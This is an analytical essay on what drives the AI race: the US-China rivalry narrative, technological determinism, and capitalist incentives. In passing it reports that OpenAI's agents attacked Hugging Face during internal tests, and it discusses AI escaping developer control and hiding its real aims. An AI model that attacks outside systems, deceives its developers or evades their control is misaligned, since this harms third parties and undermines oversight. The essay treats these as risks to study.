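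In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including China's announcement of ambitious goals for global leadership in AI. In a later chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

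He and three co-authors then traced who had promoted the story, in a 2026 paper called "When the Chips Are Down". The article in Transformer, by one of the four, draws on that work:

- In 2017, Altman warned American intelligence officials about an "AGI Manhattan Project" in China, and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
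- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was testifying before the Senate about a privacy scandal. He warned that restricting American work on things like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies.
- In 2024, a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data.

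Defence contractors used the argument as well. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* finds that since the mid-2010s, people with industry motives have mostly used the idea of an arms race with China to resist regulation.

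People have used the story to support opposite policies. Amodei uses it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. That should make people suspicious of how the argument is used, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong, because someone with a product to sell can still describe a competitor accurately. A better reason for caution, from Rendall and colleagues, is that groups with inside information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before.

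The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where the article's author works. Coefficient Giving funded two of the research organisations that, according to the article, helped shape the Biden administration's strategy of keeping advanced chips from China. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Since the article criticises the funder's past grantees, it is unlikely to have been written to serve the funder, but readers should know about the relationship.

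### What China says and does

China's published plans mostly support the critics. In 2017, the Chinese government announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from then. But its most comprehensive current blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on getting AI into factories, services and other industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through whole economies. The state has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would probably require.

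Spending is harder to interpret. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is only one company, and a large firm such as Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a Bank of China plan to invest 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so the gap is probably real, but it may reflect China's constraints more than its intentions. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and a company that can't buy enough chips will emphasize efficiency whatever its ambitions are.

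Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that bigger language models will get there and thinks that a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. He is trying to build AGI, but these views would give him little reason to join a race to build the largest data centre.

There is a serious case that the rivalry is real. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. China has told the leaders of its AI industry to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, which suggests that it considers their knowledge strategically important. Kennedy (2025), in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, argues that Chinese law compels companies to share sensitive data with the state and that the merging of civilian and military technology is contributing to an AI-powered build-up. If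 so, the state could benefit from a private company's success without an AGI project of its own. It could also have a secret project despite its dull public plans, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't appear to be racing to superintelligence "at any rate in public". A government that treats AI like electricity today could also change its mind within weeks if an American system did something alarming.

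These points make a good case that China is a strong competitor and wants to depend less on American technology, but they are much weaker evidence that it is now racing to superintelligence. If the Chinese government hasn't joined that race but might later, an agreement could still keep it out.

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, describes at least five separate AI races, with the United States well ahead in some and China close behind or ahead in others. Washington isn't consistently racing to build AGI. David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The administration has also loosened its restrictions on chip sales to China several times, which would be odd if it thought it was racing China for a decisive weapon. Governments competing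 for customers have less reason to fear a sudden breakout than governments that each expect the winner to rule the world.

Coming second would not necessarily be a disaster, even in a race to superintelligence. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model doesn't by itself give a country military domination, since factories, energy, engineers and allies matter too. In the table, this means a smaller W, and if W is small enough, the temptation to race alone disappears at much lower levels of risk.

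### A belief that makes itself true

If the game is a stag hunt, a false belief about a rival can start a real race. With the values in the table and p at 20%, a side should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will. Suppose the American government is 90% sure that China isn't racing to superintelligence, but lobbyists lower its confidence to 70%, so it starts to race. China sees the data centres and the speeches, loses its own confidence and starts racing too. The lobbyists' warning is now accurate, and both countries are worse off. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors call the story dangerous for this reason. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, share the worry and consider the story's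 power to fulfil itself more important than its accuracy.

There are signs that the rivalry between the US and China is making a slowdown harder to agree on. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls on technology and China's responses keep making each other more severe. UTS (2025), an Australian university's commentary on China's AI policy, predicted that a dispute over Nvidia's chips would push China harder towards building everything itself. The China scholar Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. When Amodei proposed a slowdown that included chip restrictions and an American lead, the Chinese newspaper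 Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back.

One anecdote and a newspaper editorial can't show how China's leaders make decisions, and the chip restrictions may have angered them more than any speech did. The restrictions also slowed Chinese AI development, so they may have made a dangerous race more hostile but less close.

American companies would still race each other even if China had no interest in superintelligence, but a single American law could restrain them all. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for the United States to lose its lead by slowing down. If so, Congress could secure some time for safety work without China's agreement, though nobody knows how many months that would be or how quickly Chinese developers would catch up.

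## Does the cause lie in the technology itself?

Technological determinists think that once a technology becomes possible and useful, somebody is usually bound to build it. In their view, this is why companies and governments compete to build AI, and different institutions would have ended up with much the same machines. If somebody is bound to build superintelligence, a law that slowed every American developer would only postpone it.

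Technological determinism combines three independent claims. The first is that inventions arrive in a more or less fixed order, as soon as earlier inventions make them possible. The second is that people can't refuse an invention that is useful enough. The third is that once people have adopted a technology, it determines how they live and govern themselves.

The claim about how people live has the longest history among philosophers. In "The Technological Society" (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that "technique", his word for the pursuit of the most efficient method in every part of life, had escaped human control. He thought people still make choices, but that efficiency determines those choices in advance. The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued more narrowly that some technologies require particular kinds of authority. An atomic bomb requires a strict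 chain of command, while solar panels can suit almost any political system. Dotson (2015) describes the "antidemocratic slant" of determinism as well recognised. If nobody can change how technology develops, there is little point in voting on it.

These arguments are mostly about what AI will do to society after it arrives. Whether anyone could have delayed or prevented its arrival depends on the claims about order and refusal.

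### Invention on schedule

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil defend both claims in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers may delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the valley floor.

Part of their evidence is that inventors who had never heard of each other have often made the same thing at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the method still used to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Separate civilisations also converged. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed apart for more than 10,000 years, but both had irrigation,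 currency, hereditary nobles, tax officials and streets laid out in grids.

Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010) offers more systematic evidence. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which 53 prehistoric inventions appeared in Africa, western Eurasia, and a region combining east Asia and Australia. The match was 0.93 on a scale where 1 means an identical order, and 0.85 when he added the Americas. He also describes six teams of physicists in four countries who each found the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction while working in wartime secrecy.

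The prehistoric match is less impressive than it looks. John Troeng, the archaeologist who compiled the list, chose inventions that had appeared independently in all three regions, so the list can't show how many appeared in only one. Some of the order also had to match, because people need thread before they can weave cloth.

Kelly also relies on the psychologist Dean Simonton, who gathered 1,546 cases of discovery and counted how many people had made each one. The counts followed the pattern that chance would produce, which Kelly takes as a sign that inventors are interchangeable. But the same pattern implies that people miss many discoveries. If each possible discovery has one finder on average in some period, and luck decides who finds what, then 37% of the discoveries have no finder, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. If the average rises to three finders, the share that nobody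 finds falls to 5%. An invention that many people are looking for is therefore almost certain to appear soon, while one that interests hardly anybody may take a long time. Many people are clearly working on AI today, but partly because investors and governments chose to put so much money into it.

Drago's *Technocalvinism* replies to Barnett and colleagues with examples of inventions that didn't follow a set schedule. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decided in advance who would be saved. The peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but built no carts, although the Maya had long, straight, paved roads. A common explanation, that they had no animals to pull carts, doesn't account for the lack of wheelbarrows, which people can push. The Greeks of the second century BC built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and nobody is known to have made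 anything so complex again until the fourteenth century. People forgot the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

These examples refute the claim that every society develops roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. They don't show that a society can do without a useful technology while its rivals have it. The Aztecs' neighbours, for example, had no wagons either. Each frontier AI developer, by contrast, has a fairly good idea of what the others are trying to build.

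Whether a technology was inevitable also depends on how precisely one describes it. Kelly thinks somebody was bound to invent the electric light bulb, since historians have listed 23 inventors of one before Thomas Edison, but he doesn't think its shape or filament was inevitable. AI may be similar. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it. Perhaps somebody would have trained such a model by the mid-2020s in almost any version of history. It doesn't follow that a few private companies had to compete to do it, or that they had to do the amount of testing they did. The claim that institutions failed to coordinate is mainly about choices like these.

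### Technologies that people have refused

As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being, and the United States almost stopped building nuclear power stations for decades. Barnett and colleagues don't think either case counts against them. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn coal or gas instead. Cloning has no such substitute, but it would take decades to bring any advantage, because a government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait for them to grow up. In their view, the real test is a technology that gives its owner a large advantage quickly and that nothing else can replace, such as nuclear weapons. They add three other failed attempts at control:

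- Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press, but they couldn't stop the spread of Protestantism.
- Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad.
- The United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s, but the software spread over the internet and the policy collapsed within five years.

In all three cases, one side was trying to keep a technology from other people who wanted it. Britain had no agreement with its competitors not to use machinery, and it was using the machines itself. These cases show that restrictions one party imposes on others tend to fail, which anyone who blames the AI race on a failure to coordinate already believes.

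The history of nuclear weapons is a better test, with mixed results. Nine countries have them, though dozens of others could probably have built them, and the world's stockpile has shrunk by more than 80% since the mid-1980s. That is a considerable achievement if the danger grows with the number of weapons and owners. But limiting superintelligence to nine builders would be a failure if a single uncontrolled system would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

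Drago mainly objects that nothing could refute the thesis. Its defenders can say that any technology people adopted offered a decisive advantage and that any they didn't adopt lacked one. The objection is fair to the essay as written, because Barnett and colleagues never specify how large or how quick the advantage has to be. Japan could have built nuclear weapons and didn't, but a determinist can call American protection a substitute. To make the thesis testable, somebody would have to rank technologies by their expected advantage before checking which ones people had adopted.

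The narrower claim, that people can't refuse a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages, may well be true, but it assumes that the builder gets those advantages. An AI that escapes its developer's control gives the developer nothing. In the philosophy teacher's model, once the risk passes the threshold, a side that trusts its rival would rather hold back, however valuable a controlled superintelligence might be. So the argument that AI is too useful to refuse assumes that AI is fairly safe, or that its builders will believe it is.

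Barnett and colleagues also concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and claim only that humanity seems unable to give one up entirely. That is a large concession, because Amodei is asking for an extra year or two, and hardly anyone in the race proposes giving up advanced AI forever.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from a blogger who also believes in technological determinism, answers their image of the stream by pointing out that water runs downhill, but some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The blogger adds that how an inevitable change happens still matters. The British Empire was too expensive to last, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. In the blogger's view, anyone who speeds up AI leaves less time to prepare for it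 and is responsible for the added risk, even if AI would have come eventually.

Mechanize has a commercial reason to resist that conclusion. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable", and engineers with doubts will find it easier to join if they believe the work would happen anyway. Drago argues that people who truly believed in inevitability wouldn't need to recruit. This is unfair, since someone can be sure that a railway is coming and still want to own it. But if Mechanize can accelerate automation, the date isn't fixed, and other people could presumably delay it. Drago has an interest too, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI that would act for individual people, one of the alternatives to full automation that he recommends.

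### Building the seat belt first

If the order of inventions isn't completely fixed, people might develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the example of the seat belt, which somebody could have invented before the car. Researchers can also prepare a vaccine before a disease spreads, or develop a cleaner substitute for a harmful technology.

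Drago's example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar power while they were much more expensive than coal, manufacturers learned to produce the equipment cheaply, and wind and solar now compete on price. Barnett and colleagues would presumably say that control is easy in energy because there are substitutes. Drago can answer, more convincingly, that clean power became an affordable substitute only because people paid for it through years when it made no commercial sense.

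He overstates how far the change has gone, though. He says renewables produce close to half of the world's electricity, but that figure is nearer to their share of generating capacity. In 2024 they produced about a third of the world's electricity, and the world burned a record amount of fossil fuel. The subsidies brought a useful technology forward by years, perhaps decades, but they haven't yet reduced the world's use of fossil fuels.

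Drago wants AI that helps people do their jobs instead of fully autonomous AI. Barnett and colleagues think this kind of AI would lose on cost. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Drago hopes tools for ordinary people would improve faster because they would have more customers, but he admits he can't guarantee it. He also relied on autonomous systems being clumsy in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since then.

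Dafoe supports the general idea but doubts that it can work often. It requires finding two practical technical paths and foreseeing where each will lead, which is extremely hard. The work may also make little difference if companies would have done it anyway. For example, researchers who worried about AI safety developed a way of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Chatbots needed something like it to become good products, so without those researchers the method might have arrived only a couple of years later. Dafoe would therefore concentrate on problems that the market won't solve in time, such as an AI that hides its real aims from its developers.

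This approach is attractive because it needs no agreement. One developer's work can make its rivals' AI safer even if nobody slows down, as in Katja Grace's model of shared safety research.

### Who pushes people through the door

Dafoe began his career by asking why technology so often seems to follow its own course. Scholars who study one invention closely find people guessing, arguing and making choices, while those who compare centuries find steady trends that nobody seems to have chosen. In 2015, Dafoe proposed "military-economic adaptationism", a theory that accounts for both.

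A group can ignore a new technology as long as nobody else uses it against them. But if another group uses it to become richer or stronger, the first has to adopt it too or risk losing its land, trade or independence. Over the long run, ways of life survive if they compete well, whether or not the people living them would have chosen them. Some historians say that technology only opens a door and doesn't force anyone to do anything, but Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition "forces us through".

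Dafoe's main example is Japan. From the early seventeenth century, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. By his account, the Japanese eventually forgot how to make them, though some historians think they never gave up guns so completely. Japan kept largely to itself for about two hundred years. In 1853, US Navy Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. The shogunate fell within fifteen years, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

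Dafoe tells the story to show that Japan could choose to give up guns only until a stronger competitor arrived. It also shows how a country could give up a weapon at all. Before the shogunate, Japanese lords had fought one another for more than a century, and a lord who gave up guns alone would have been defeated. The shoguns ended the wars and could then restrain all the lords at once. Their institutions solved the problem inside Japan but failed when a rival they couldn't control arrived. The American government is in a similar position today, with authority over its own AI companies but not over China's.

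In this form, determinism sounds a lot like Scott Alexander's multipolar traps and relies on the same mechanism as the coordination diagnosis. The two views differ on whether institutions can change the result. A small example shows why each can seem right. Suppose five developers are trying to build a superintelligence, each would need ten years on average if it worked alone, and luck decides who finishes first.

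| What the developers do | Average wait for the first superintelligence |
|---|---|
| All five work at full speed | 2 years |
| One gives up | 2.5 years |
| Four work at half speed and one at full speed | 3.3 years |
| All five work at half speed | 4 years |

In this example, a developer that gives up its whole business delays superintelligence by only six months, so to that developer the technology looks unstoppable. If all five developers slow down, the wait doubles, and if one refuses, the other four still gain two thirds of the extra time. The example leaves out a lot, including the possibility that new developers will join or that the one that refuses to slow down will be the least careful. But it shows that an outcome can be nearly inevitable for each participant acting alone and still depend heavily on what they do together.

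Dafoe isn't a fatalist. He points out that military competition has declined in modern times, which should weaken the pressure to adopt every new weapon. He also thinks that if humanity could act together, it could manage quite well with AI it only partly trusted, by restricting the AI to safe uses. He now leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the competitors, but he proposed the theory years before taking the job.

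To decide between the two views, we would need to know whether rivals have ever agreed to forgo a very advantageous technology and kept the agreement. The best evidence comes from arms-control and environmental treaties. Prehistoric tools and simultaneous patents are of little help, because in those cases nobody was trying to stop developing the technology.

### Drawing from the urn

Bostrom, who also co-wrote "Racing to the Precipice", blames both technology and institutions in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have never drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

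Nuclear weapons require rare materials and enormous factories, but nobody knew beforehand that they would be so hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found an easy method, such as passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Anyone with a grudge could then have destroyed a city. Such inventions, which Bostrom calls black balls, could be very rare and still matter. If one invention in a thousand is a black ball, the chance of at least one among a thousand inventions is 63%.

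The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world like the present one, where governments can't reliably stop small groups from doing enormous harm, no authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would use almost any weapon.

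Not all of his black balls involve a race. The home-made bomb is dangerous because a few people want to destroy things, and no bargain among competitors would stop them. Another technology might tempt each of two powerful states to attack first out of fear of the other. Another might let millions of people each do a little damage for a small gain, like the owners of the fish farms. A technology could also be dangerous in a way its inventors overlooked, as some physicists feared the first atomic bomb might be.

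Superintelligence could belong to more than one of these groups. Rivals might rush to build it although they know the risk, which would be a coordination failure. But its developers might misunderstand it so badly that even a monopolist with plenty of time would make the same mistake. Or it might become so cheap that a few malicious people could build it. A failure to coordinate explains only the first danger, though a race makes the second worse by leaving less time to find the mistake.

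On this account, the same invention can be survivable in a well-governed world and ruinous in a badly governed one. The technology and the weak governance both contribute to the disaster, as a spark and a dry forest both contribute to a fire, so it is more useful to ask which of them people can change. Bostrom is close to the determinists on this question. He had earlier conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will sooner or later obtain every important capability that is possible. He therefore looks mainly to governance, although some of the remedies he considers, such as far more intrusive surveillance, would also be dangerous.

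In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI itself helps decide its future. They distinguish inventing a technology from putting it to use, which can be slow. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and other cautious organisations to adopt AI slowly too, giving people many chances to decide how to use it. They accept that companies may race to release unsafe products, but treat this as a problem for each industry to handle on its own. In self-driving cars, for instance, Waymo has prospered with a strong safety record, while its less careful competitor Cruise shut down its robotaxi business after a serious accident.

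This is a good reply to Barnett and colleagues, who think that any nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. If adoption takes decades, a nation that starts a year late loses little. But slow adoption protects people only from harms that come from ordinary use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI, where governments most fear falling behind, out of their analysis.

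Narayanan and Kapoor's argument challenges the view that the race is a coordination failure nearly as much as it challenges determinism. A company that expected adoption to be slow and customers to prefer careful suppliers would have much less reason to rush, whatever its rivals did. If the argument is right, companies are racing partly because they overestimate the value of a short lead, and some might slow down without any agreement once they realized this.

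## Does the cause lie in capitalism or the wider social order?

A short lead's value to a company depends partly on who owns the company, what its investors expect and who pays when its products do harm. People made those arrangements and could change them. Critics on the left object that the phrase "coordination failure" makes the AI race sound like a problem nobody is responsible for, when particular owners, laws and incentives produced it.

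These critics often treat three questions as one: why there is a race at all, why it is so fast, and who receives the gains. Capitalism could explain one of these without explaining the others.

In *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...*, a blog post about these people's silence on capitalism, the sociologist Mark Carrigan attributes the race to AGI to capitalist competition. He objects mainly to the language the physicist Max Tegmark used in an interview to explain the race, that "Moloch is tricking us into doing it". Carrigan thinks Tegmark sometimes meant competition between capitalist firms, and sometimes spoke as if Moloch were a real force that could excuse the people doing the damage. The short post doesn't discuss who gains from capitalist competition or what would end it.

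He has a point, since nobody can sue or tax an abstraction like Moloch. But Scott Alexander includes capitalism among his fourteen examples, along with arms races, cancer and the United States Congress. If the same mechanism is at work in all of them, abolishing capitalism would remove only some of the traps. The name "Moloch" is less helpful for choosing a remedy, because a price war and an arms race need different ones.

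### Private profit and public risk

In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, Lovely (2024) blames the pursuit of profit. He expects companies to keep "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear".

The law makes such risks more attractive to owners. Shareholders in a limited company can lose what they invested but not their other property, a protection that became widely available in Britain only in 1855. Suppose a $500 billion company could make another $50 billion by releasing a model early, but with a 5% chance of a disaster that bankrupts it and does $10 trillion of damage. On average, the early release would gain shareholders about $22 billion, but it would cost them about $450 billion if they had to pay for all the damage. A company with no competitors would have the same incentive, so a pact among developers wouldn't remove it.

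In Lovely's account, competitive pressure comes through investors. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all began as independent organisations with a mission, and all came to depend on much larger companies for money. One developer told him that the heads of the AI labs mostly want profit as a way to raise funds, because they expect AI to make money unnecessary, but that their investors press for profit anyway. In 2017, DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google because they worried about what it would do with their inventions. Google raised their pay and stock awards, and they stayed.

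OpenAI had a stronger safeguard, a nonprofit board with a legal duty to humanity instead of to investors. The board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, which had a large stake in OpenAI, offered jobs to him and every employee, most of the staff threatened to accept, and he was back in charge within a week. This shows how little power the board had once a major investor and most of the staff opposed it. It is weaker evidence that profit took priority over safety, because the board seems to have acted mainly out of distrust of Altman, as Lovely himself reports.

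He also describes people with motives other than profit. Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton said that "we should not resist succession" by machines. Someone who wants to be remembered for building humanity's successor would still want that in a socialist country.

Lovely says the owners gain. Microsoft's value rose by nearly $1 trillion in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He doesn't propose a single way to end the race, but he wants socialists, who had mostly ignored the danger of extinction, to help decide what happens. He ends by describing the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity", although he also quotes Deger Turan, president of the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, who defines existential risk as "failure to coordinate in the face of a risk". The two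 descriptions are compatible if capitalism is one of the things that make coordination hard.

### A doctor with five times the patients

*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 Schneier on Security essay by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, illustrates the distinction with an AI assistant for doctors. The assistant could give each doctor more time with patients, or managers could use it to give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. The technology is the same in both cases, so market incentives determine which happens.

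Sanders and Schneier apply this to the race itself, arguing that nothing about AI requires companies to keep training new models at the largest possible scale or to run them on every web search. They say companies choose to do this because of how markets reward them. They contrast the leading American developers with Chinese ones, which give away smaller and cheaper models, and with Apertus, a Swiss model that public institutions trained on licensed data using existing public computers and hydropower.

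Both contrasts are less clear than they seem. Several leading Chinese developers are private companies with investors, and American chip restrictions have given them a strong reason to economise. Apertus shows that a public body can build a useful model without joining the race, but the model is well behind the frontier, and it isn't evidence of how careful a public developer would be if it were competing to build the most powerful AI in the world.

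Sanders and Schneier want to steer AI away from concentrating power by making companies pay their energy and environmental costs, taxing and redistributing profits, enforcing antitrust law and giving corporations duties to more people than their majority shareholders. They don't want to end the race or even slow AI down, and they think China's success with open models shows that any pledge to scale back would be futile. That is an argument about coordination, since someone outside the pledge would make it fail by carrying on.

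Their reforms might make AI fairer without making it safer. An AI that escapes its developer's control is a technological problem by their own definition, and redistributing profits doesn't fix it. Antitrust enforcement could even make the race more dangerous if it led to more competitors, as the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies. Polborn's model implies the opposite once there are more than two competitors.

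### Cheap labour and idle capital

Marxists have two different explanations of why so much money goes into AI.

One explanation is that employers want to save on wages. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI*, published in July 2026, calls AI "a machine for shifting income and power from labor to capital". Skilled workers can bargain for good pay because employers need what they know. If a computer can supply the same knowledge more cheaply, the workers lose bargaining power to their employers. The article calls for a socialist movement against AI and opposes public ownership because a nationalised AI would still cheapen labour.

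This explains why investors want AI but not why they are in a hurry. Employers as a group could save just as much on wages with an AI that arrived five years later and had been properly tested. Marx himself gave a reason to hurry, which is that the first manufacturer to install a better machine can sell at the old price and keep the savings as extra profit. Its rivals then have to install the machine too, the price falls, and the extra profit disappears. Each owner has to move quickly because the others will, which is much the same trap that Alexander describes.

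The other explanation is that owners are investing in AI because they have run out of better places to put their money. Timcke, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, treats the AI boom as a response to a crisis of profitability in an American economy that is losing its dominance. He relies on Marx's claim that only labour creates surplus value, the part of a product's value that goes to owners instead of workers. The rate of profit is surplus value divided by all the capital invested. If a company spends 100 on machinery and 100 on wages and makes a surplus of 100, its rate of profit is 50%. If competition forces it to spend 300 on machinery while wages and surplus stay the same, the rate falls to 25%. On Marx's assumptions, owners therefore have their own collective action problem, because each company mechanises to get ahead and together they lower the rate of profit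 for everyone.

Timcke considers AI an extreme case because chips and data centres cost far more than researchers. He describes valuations that depend on profits nobody has yet made, such as OpenAI's $300 billion when its annualised revenue was $12 billion. Shareholders gain as long as other investors believe in those profits, while some Kenyan workers who label training data earn $1 to $2 an hour. He expects the boom to end in mergers, a crash, or an industry that governments regulate like a utility. The race could then slow because the money had run out, even without an agreement to slow it.

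The main AI companies hadn't published audited accounts, and Timcke claims only that his figures are consistent with his hypothesis. Some of them count against it. He reports that Anthropic's annual revenue grew from $5 billion, when investors valued the company at about $61 billion, to $47 billion by mid-2026. Customers have paid far more than one would expect in a purely speculative boom, though revenue isn't profit, and the valuation rose even faster. Most economists also reject the idea that only labour creates value, so they would look for a different reason why profits might fall.

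If he is right, the pace of AI development should depend mainly on how easily companies can raise money, rather than on what their rivals are doing, as the coordination diagnosis implies. So far, companies have had plentiful money and fast-moving rivals at the same time, so it is hard to tell which matters more.

### How missiles became accurate

The American military's first intercontinental missiles could miss by a mile or more. By the late 1980s, its best ones landed within roughly a hundred metres of their targets. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues in *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 history of missile guidance, that this improvement was neither natural nor inevitable.

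He traces the improvement to people and organisations that wanted it. Charles Stark Draper and his laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent decades promoting guidance systems that needed no signals from outside the missile. The US Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, which requires great precision. The Navy cared less about accuracy at first because it intended its first submarine missiles mainly for cities, where a near miss would kill almost as many people. Airlines bought navigation instruments based on the same principles, but wanted them to be cheap and reliable. Once the instruments were accurate enough to guide a plane across an ocean, their makers had little reason to make them more accurate.

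MacKenzie argues that a technological trend is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who expect missiles to become more accurate fund the next improvement because they don't want to be left with an obsolete weapon. AI companies may be doing something similar when they order chips years in advance because they expect larger models to be better.

The historian David Noble described a comparable choice in factories. After the Second World War, engineers could automate a machine tool by recording a skilled machinist's movements or by programming it from an office. Office programming became the standard method. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* cites Noble's work as evidence that capitalists chose the machines that moved knowledge from workers to managers, even when those machines were less efficient.

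These histories are good evidence against determinism but much weaker evidence that capitalism is to blame, because the American military paid for much of the work in both cases. Contractors profited from missiles, but the demand for accuracy came mainly from military planners. The social order that shaped these machines included generals and university laboratories as well as shareholders.

### Races without capitalists

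The main reply to all these critics is that states without private capital would race too. This follows from Barnett and colleagues' argument that no society can refuse a technology with overwhelming advantages. The Soviet Union and China before its market reforms are test cases for this reply.

The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States and eventually built a larger stockpile than the Americans ever had. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes how the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s made Americans feel vulnerable and brought the arms race to a particularly dangerous point. Soviet documents later showed that American analysts had overestimated the missiles' accuracy. Each side was responding partly to a rival it misunderstood, and neither needed a profit motive to do so.

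The Soviet biological weapons programme is an even clearer case of public ownership failing to make dangerous work safe or its managers honest. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat for years.

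China started its nuclear weapons programme in the 1950s and continued it through a famine that killed tens of millions. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, less than three years after its first atomic bomb. But for decades it kept a few hundred warheads at most, while the two superpowers built tens of thousands. Although China's arsenal has grown quickly in recent years, its earlier restraint shows that a government can race to get a weapon and then decide it has enough.

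Distrust between two states seems to be enough to start an arms race, whatever their economic systems. The Soviet Union and China were both ruled by communist parties, yet they became enemies and fought on their border in 1969. A Marxist could answer that capitalist rivals forced both countries to arm. This has some merit, since neither had the chance to develop without capitalist enemies, but it doesn't explain why they turned against each other.

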